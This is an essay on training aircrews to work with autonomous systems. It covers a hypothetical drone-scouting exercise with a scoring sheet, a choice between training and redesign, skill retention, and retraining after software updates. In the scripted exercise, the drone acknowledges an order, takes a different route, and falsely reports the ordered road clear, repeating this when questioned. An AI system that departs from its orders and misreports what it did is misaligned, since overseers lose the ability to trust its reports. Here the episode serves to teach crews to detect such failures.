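7. Link the skills back to the team's goals, then train people or change the roles.

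In one hypothetical exercise, a helicopter crew uses a scout drone to search a road before a supply convoy travels on it. The drone flies the route and labels vehicles. The co-pilot, who commands the mission, watches the drone's position on a map, while a crewman watches its camera and the pilot flies the helicopter. The convoy's decision to move depends critically on the drone's report, so the exercise should test whether the crew notices a false one. Its timings and points would need trials with real crews.

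In a 15-minute briefing, the instructor gives the crew the drone's test record. The drone labels vehicles reliably in daylight, but it has sometimes taken the wrong road at a junction. The crew decides who watches what, and what will make them stop the drone. The instructor does not say whether the drone will fail today.

*Flight, 40 minutes.*

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The drone leaves the road to avoid a rain shower and reports why. This is correct. |
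| 15 | At a quarry, the co-pilot orders it to search the main road to a bridge, 6 km away. It confirms the order, then follows a 4 km farm track to the same bridge. |
| 16 | Another aircraft calls the co-pilot on the radio about a routine matter. |
| 19 | The drone reports that the main road is clear. |
| 20 | The convoy commander asks whether he can go. |
| 30 | The drone reports a vehicle beside the bridge. This is correct. |

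The error in the drone's report at minute 19 is an autonomy failure, because every screen works and the message looks normal. Each crew member has one clue to the error. The co-pilot's map shows the drone away from the main road, and the crewman's camera shows gravel where the briefing photographs show tarmac. The pilot can work out that at 60 km/h the drone should take six minutes, not four.

If the crew asks the drone to confirm, it repeats that the road is clear. If the crew sends it back along the main road, it finds a truck blocking the way. If the crew releases the convoy, the instructor lets the convoy drive up to the truck. Some crews should fly a version in which the drone takes the right road, so that crews don't tell each other it always fails at the quarry.

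| Skill | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Someone reports a sign unasked | Someone reports it when asked | Nobody mentions a sign |
| Situational awareness | Crew sees the error before minute 19 | Crew sees it before answering the convoy | Crew misses it |
| Calibrated trust | Crew accepts the detour at minute 8, checks the route at the quarry, and still uses the vehicle report at minute 30 | Two of these | One or none |
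| Decision making | Crew holds the convoy until it has searched the main road | Crew holds it, then accepts the drone's second assurance | Crew releases it at once |
| Tasking | Co-pilot names who is watching the drone and gives it a landmark to follow | One of these | Neither |
| Workload | Co-pilot postpones the radio call or hands over the map | Co-pilot does both jobs, but late | Nobody watches the map during the call |
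| Debriefing | Crew finds the first sign and who had it | Crew finds it after a prompt | Crew only blames the drone |

The sheet has seven rows because RAF instructors complained about long sheets. Each score is defined by an action instead of a vague standard such as "above average". A crew could score 12 out of 14 and still send the convoy towards the truck, so a crew that scores zero for decision making should fly the exercise again, whatever its total.

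*Debrief, 30 minutes.* The crew gives its account first. Then the instructor replays the drone's message beside its track and asks the NUTA questions. Suppose the crewman says he noticed the gravel but thought the drone was making another sensible detour, as it had at the shower. He saw the sign but misunderstood it, so telling him to watch the screen more carefully would not help. He should learn to expect a reason whenever the drone leaves its route. It gave one at minute 8 but none at minute 15.

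Two instructors should score recordings of the same crews, since Allsop and Hurcomb found differences between instructors. Suppose they judge whether someone reported a sign without being asked in each of 20 recordings, and agree on 16, or 80%. If each instructor ticks "yes" for 14 of the 20, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this and gives (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. This is only moderate agreement, so the instructors would need to settle on clearer definitions before the scores counted towards a pilot's qualification.

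The exercise needs a second member of staff to run the drone. One RAF interviewee described a single instructor who had to operate the simulator and play both air traffic control and the other pilot while teaching. The exercise may not need an expensive simulator. Pollitt and colleagues cite research in which simpler, carefully designed simulations developed coordination and problem solving at least as well as realistic ones, so a map, a video feed and a radio in a classroom might be enough.

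### Train the crew or change the machine

Training is often the cheapest remedy, which makes it tempting to use for everything. Anania and colleagues note that uncrewed systems often reach units before anyone fully understands how to use them. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made five recommendations for better use of autonomy. Anania and colleagues interpret all five as relying mainly on training.

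The case for changing the machine is that a good design change protects every crew, including tired and newly arrived ones, and does not fade. If the scout drone's map coloured the stretch of road it had actually searched, the crew could see the mistake at a glance. The Boeing 737 MAX, discussed in a 2025 paper by Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers that Air University summarises, is an extreme example of leaving the problem to the crew. A system that pushed the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor. Boeing left the system out of the flight manuals, so pilots had to deal with the failure of something they did not know existed. Beers concludes that designers should not rely on perfect human performance in a crisis.

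Training is still necessary because changes to a weapon system take years and designers cannot foresee every failure. Some changes also create new problems, as when explanations on a display gave busy aviators more to read. Exercise results can help to decide between training and redesign. If one crew in ten misses a sign, that crew needs practice, but if eight in ten miss it, the developer should make it easier to see. The Defense Science Board also asked for a way to pass operators' experience back to designers, and debriefs could provide one if someone collected the results.

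### Which skills to keep without the machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that when automation fails, operators need the skills it has taken over, often at the worst moment. In another student paper summarised by Air University, Major Justin Gates gives the example of Air France flight 447. The aircraft lost its airspeed data, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots were not ready to fly by hand. Gates wants crew resource management to include more manual flying.

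No unit has time to maintain every old skill. Reid proposes a "competence line" that sorts tasks into those for machines, those for people and machines together, and those that soldiers must still be able to do without machines. She leaves it to commanders to identify what their soldiers need. If every commander sorts tasks differently, soldiers arriving from other units will lack skills that their new unit expects them to have.

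A more consistent way to decide which skills to maintain is to ask what people must do in the first minutes after the machine stops. A pilot must fly the aircraft immediately, so she needs regular practice without the autopilot. The helicopter crew can hold the convoy and search the road more slowly, so they need map reading and occasional practice at searching. No staff could sort 50,000 images by hand in an hour, so keeping up that skill would be pointless. But the staff still need people who can read an image well enough to judge a sample of the machine's work.

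Sometimes people could never realistically take over from a machine. A third student, Captain Hudson Pearce, notes that the speed of a drone attack can overwhelm its human defenders. Their backup would have to be another machine or a plan to disperse, and training them to do the defence computer's job would give false comfort. For the skills people still need to keep, simulator sessions without the machine, some unannounced, would show how fast they are losing them.

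### Retraining after software updates

Dubrow and Orvis warn that an AI system may change from day to day, or even hour to hour, without its users knowing what has changed or being able to postpone the change. An update that improves the machine can still make the team perform worse. For example, the operator had learned to accept her vehicle classifier's labels only in clear air. An update might raise the classifier's accuracy in smoke from 60% to 95% but lower it in clear air from 90% to 70%. Its average accuracy would rise from 75% to 82.5%, but if she kept her old habit, she would accept the less accurate labels and reject the more accurate ones.

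| | Old software | New software, old habit | New software, new habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90% (accepts the label) | 70% (accepts the label) | 75% (decides herself) |
| Smoke | 75% (decides herself) | 75% (decides herself) | 95% (accepts the label) |
| Overall | 82.5% | 72.5% | 85% |

If nobody tells her about the change, her accuracy falls by ten percentage points. If she learns the new pattern, it rises by 2.5.

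Retraining everyone after every update would take a lot of time. A squadron of 20 aircrew would lose 120 working days a year if updates came monthly and each required half a day of training. CNA expects that keeping pace with such technology may require near-constant training, which would greatly raise the cost of lost skills. Dubrow and Orvis would also select people who tolerate ambiguity and adapt quickly. Such people may take updates more calmly, but they still need to know how each one has changed the machine's weak points.

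Developers could reduce the training burden by running the same scenarios before and after each update and listing every change in behaviour. A change that crews cannot notice would need no training. A new way of reporting might need a paragraph in the daily briefing, and a new pattern of errors would need a simulator session before the next mission. Anania and colleagues' proposal for refresher modules on a system's reliability and limits would fit this scheme. A fixed set of scenarios misses changes that show up only elsewhere, so crews would also have to report surprises.

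Commanders could also freeze the software for the length of a deployment, so that the crew fights with the same machine it trained with. However, known faults, including security holes, would stay open until the deployment ended. A sensible compromise would be to install urgent repairs and delay all other updates until the unit has time to practise with them.
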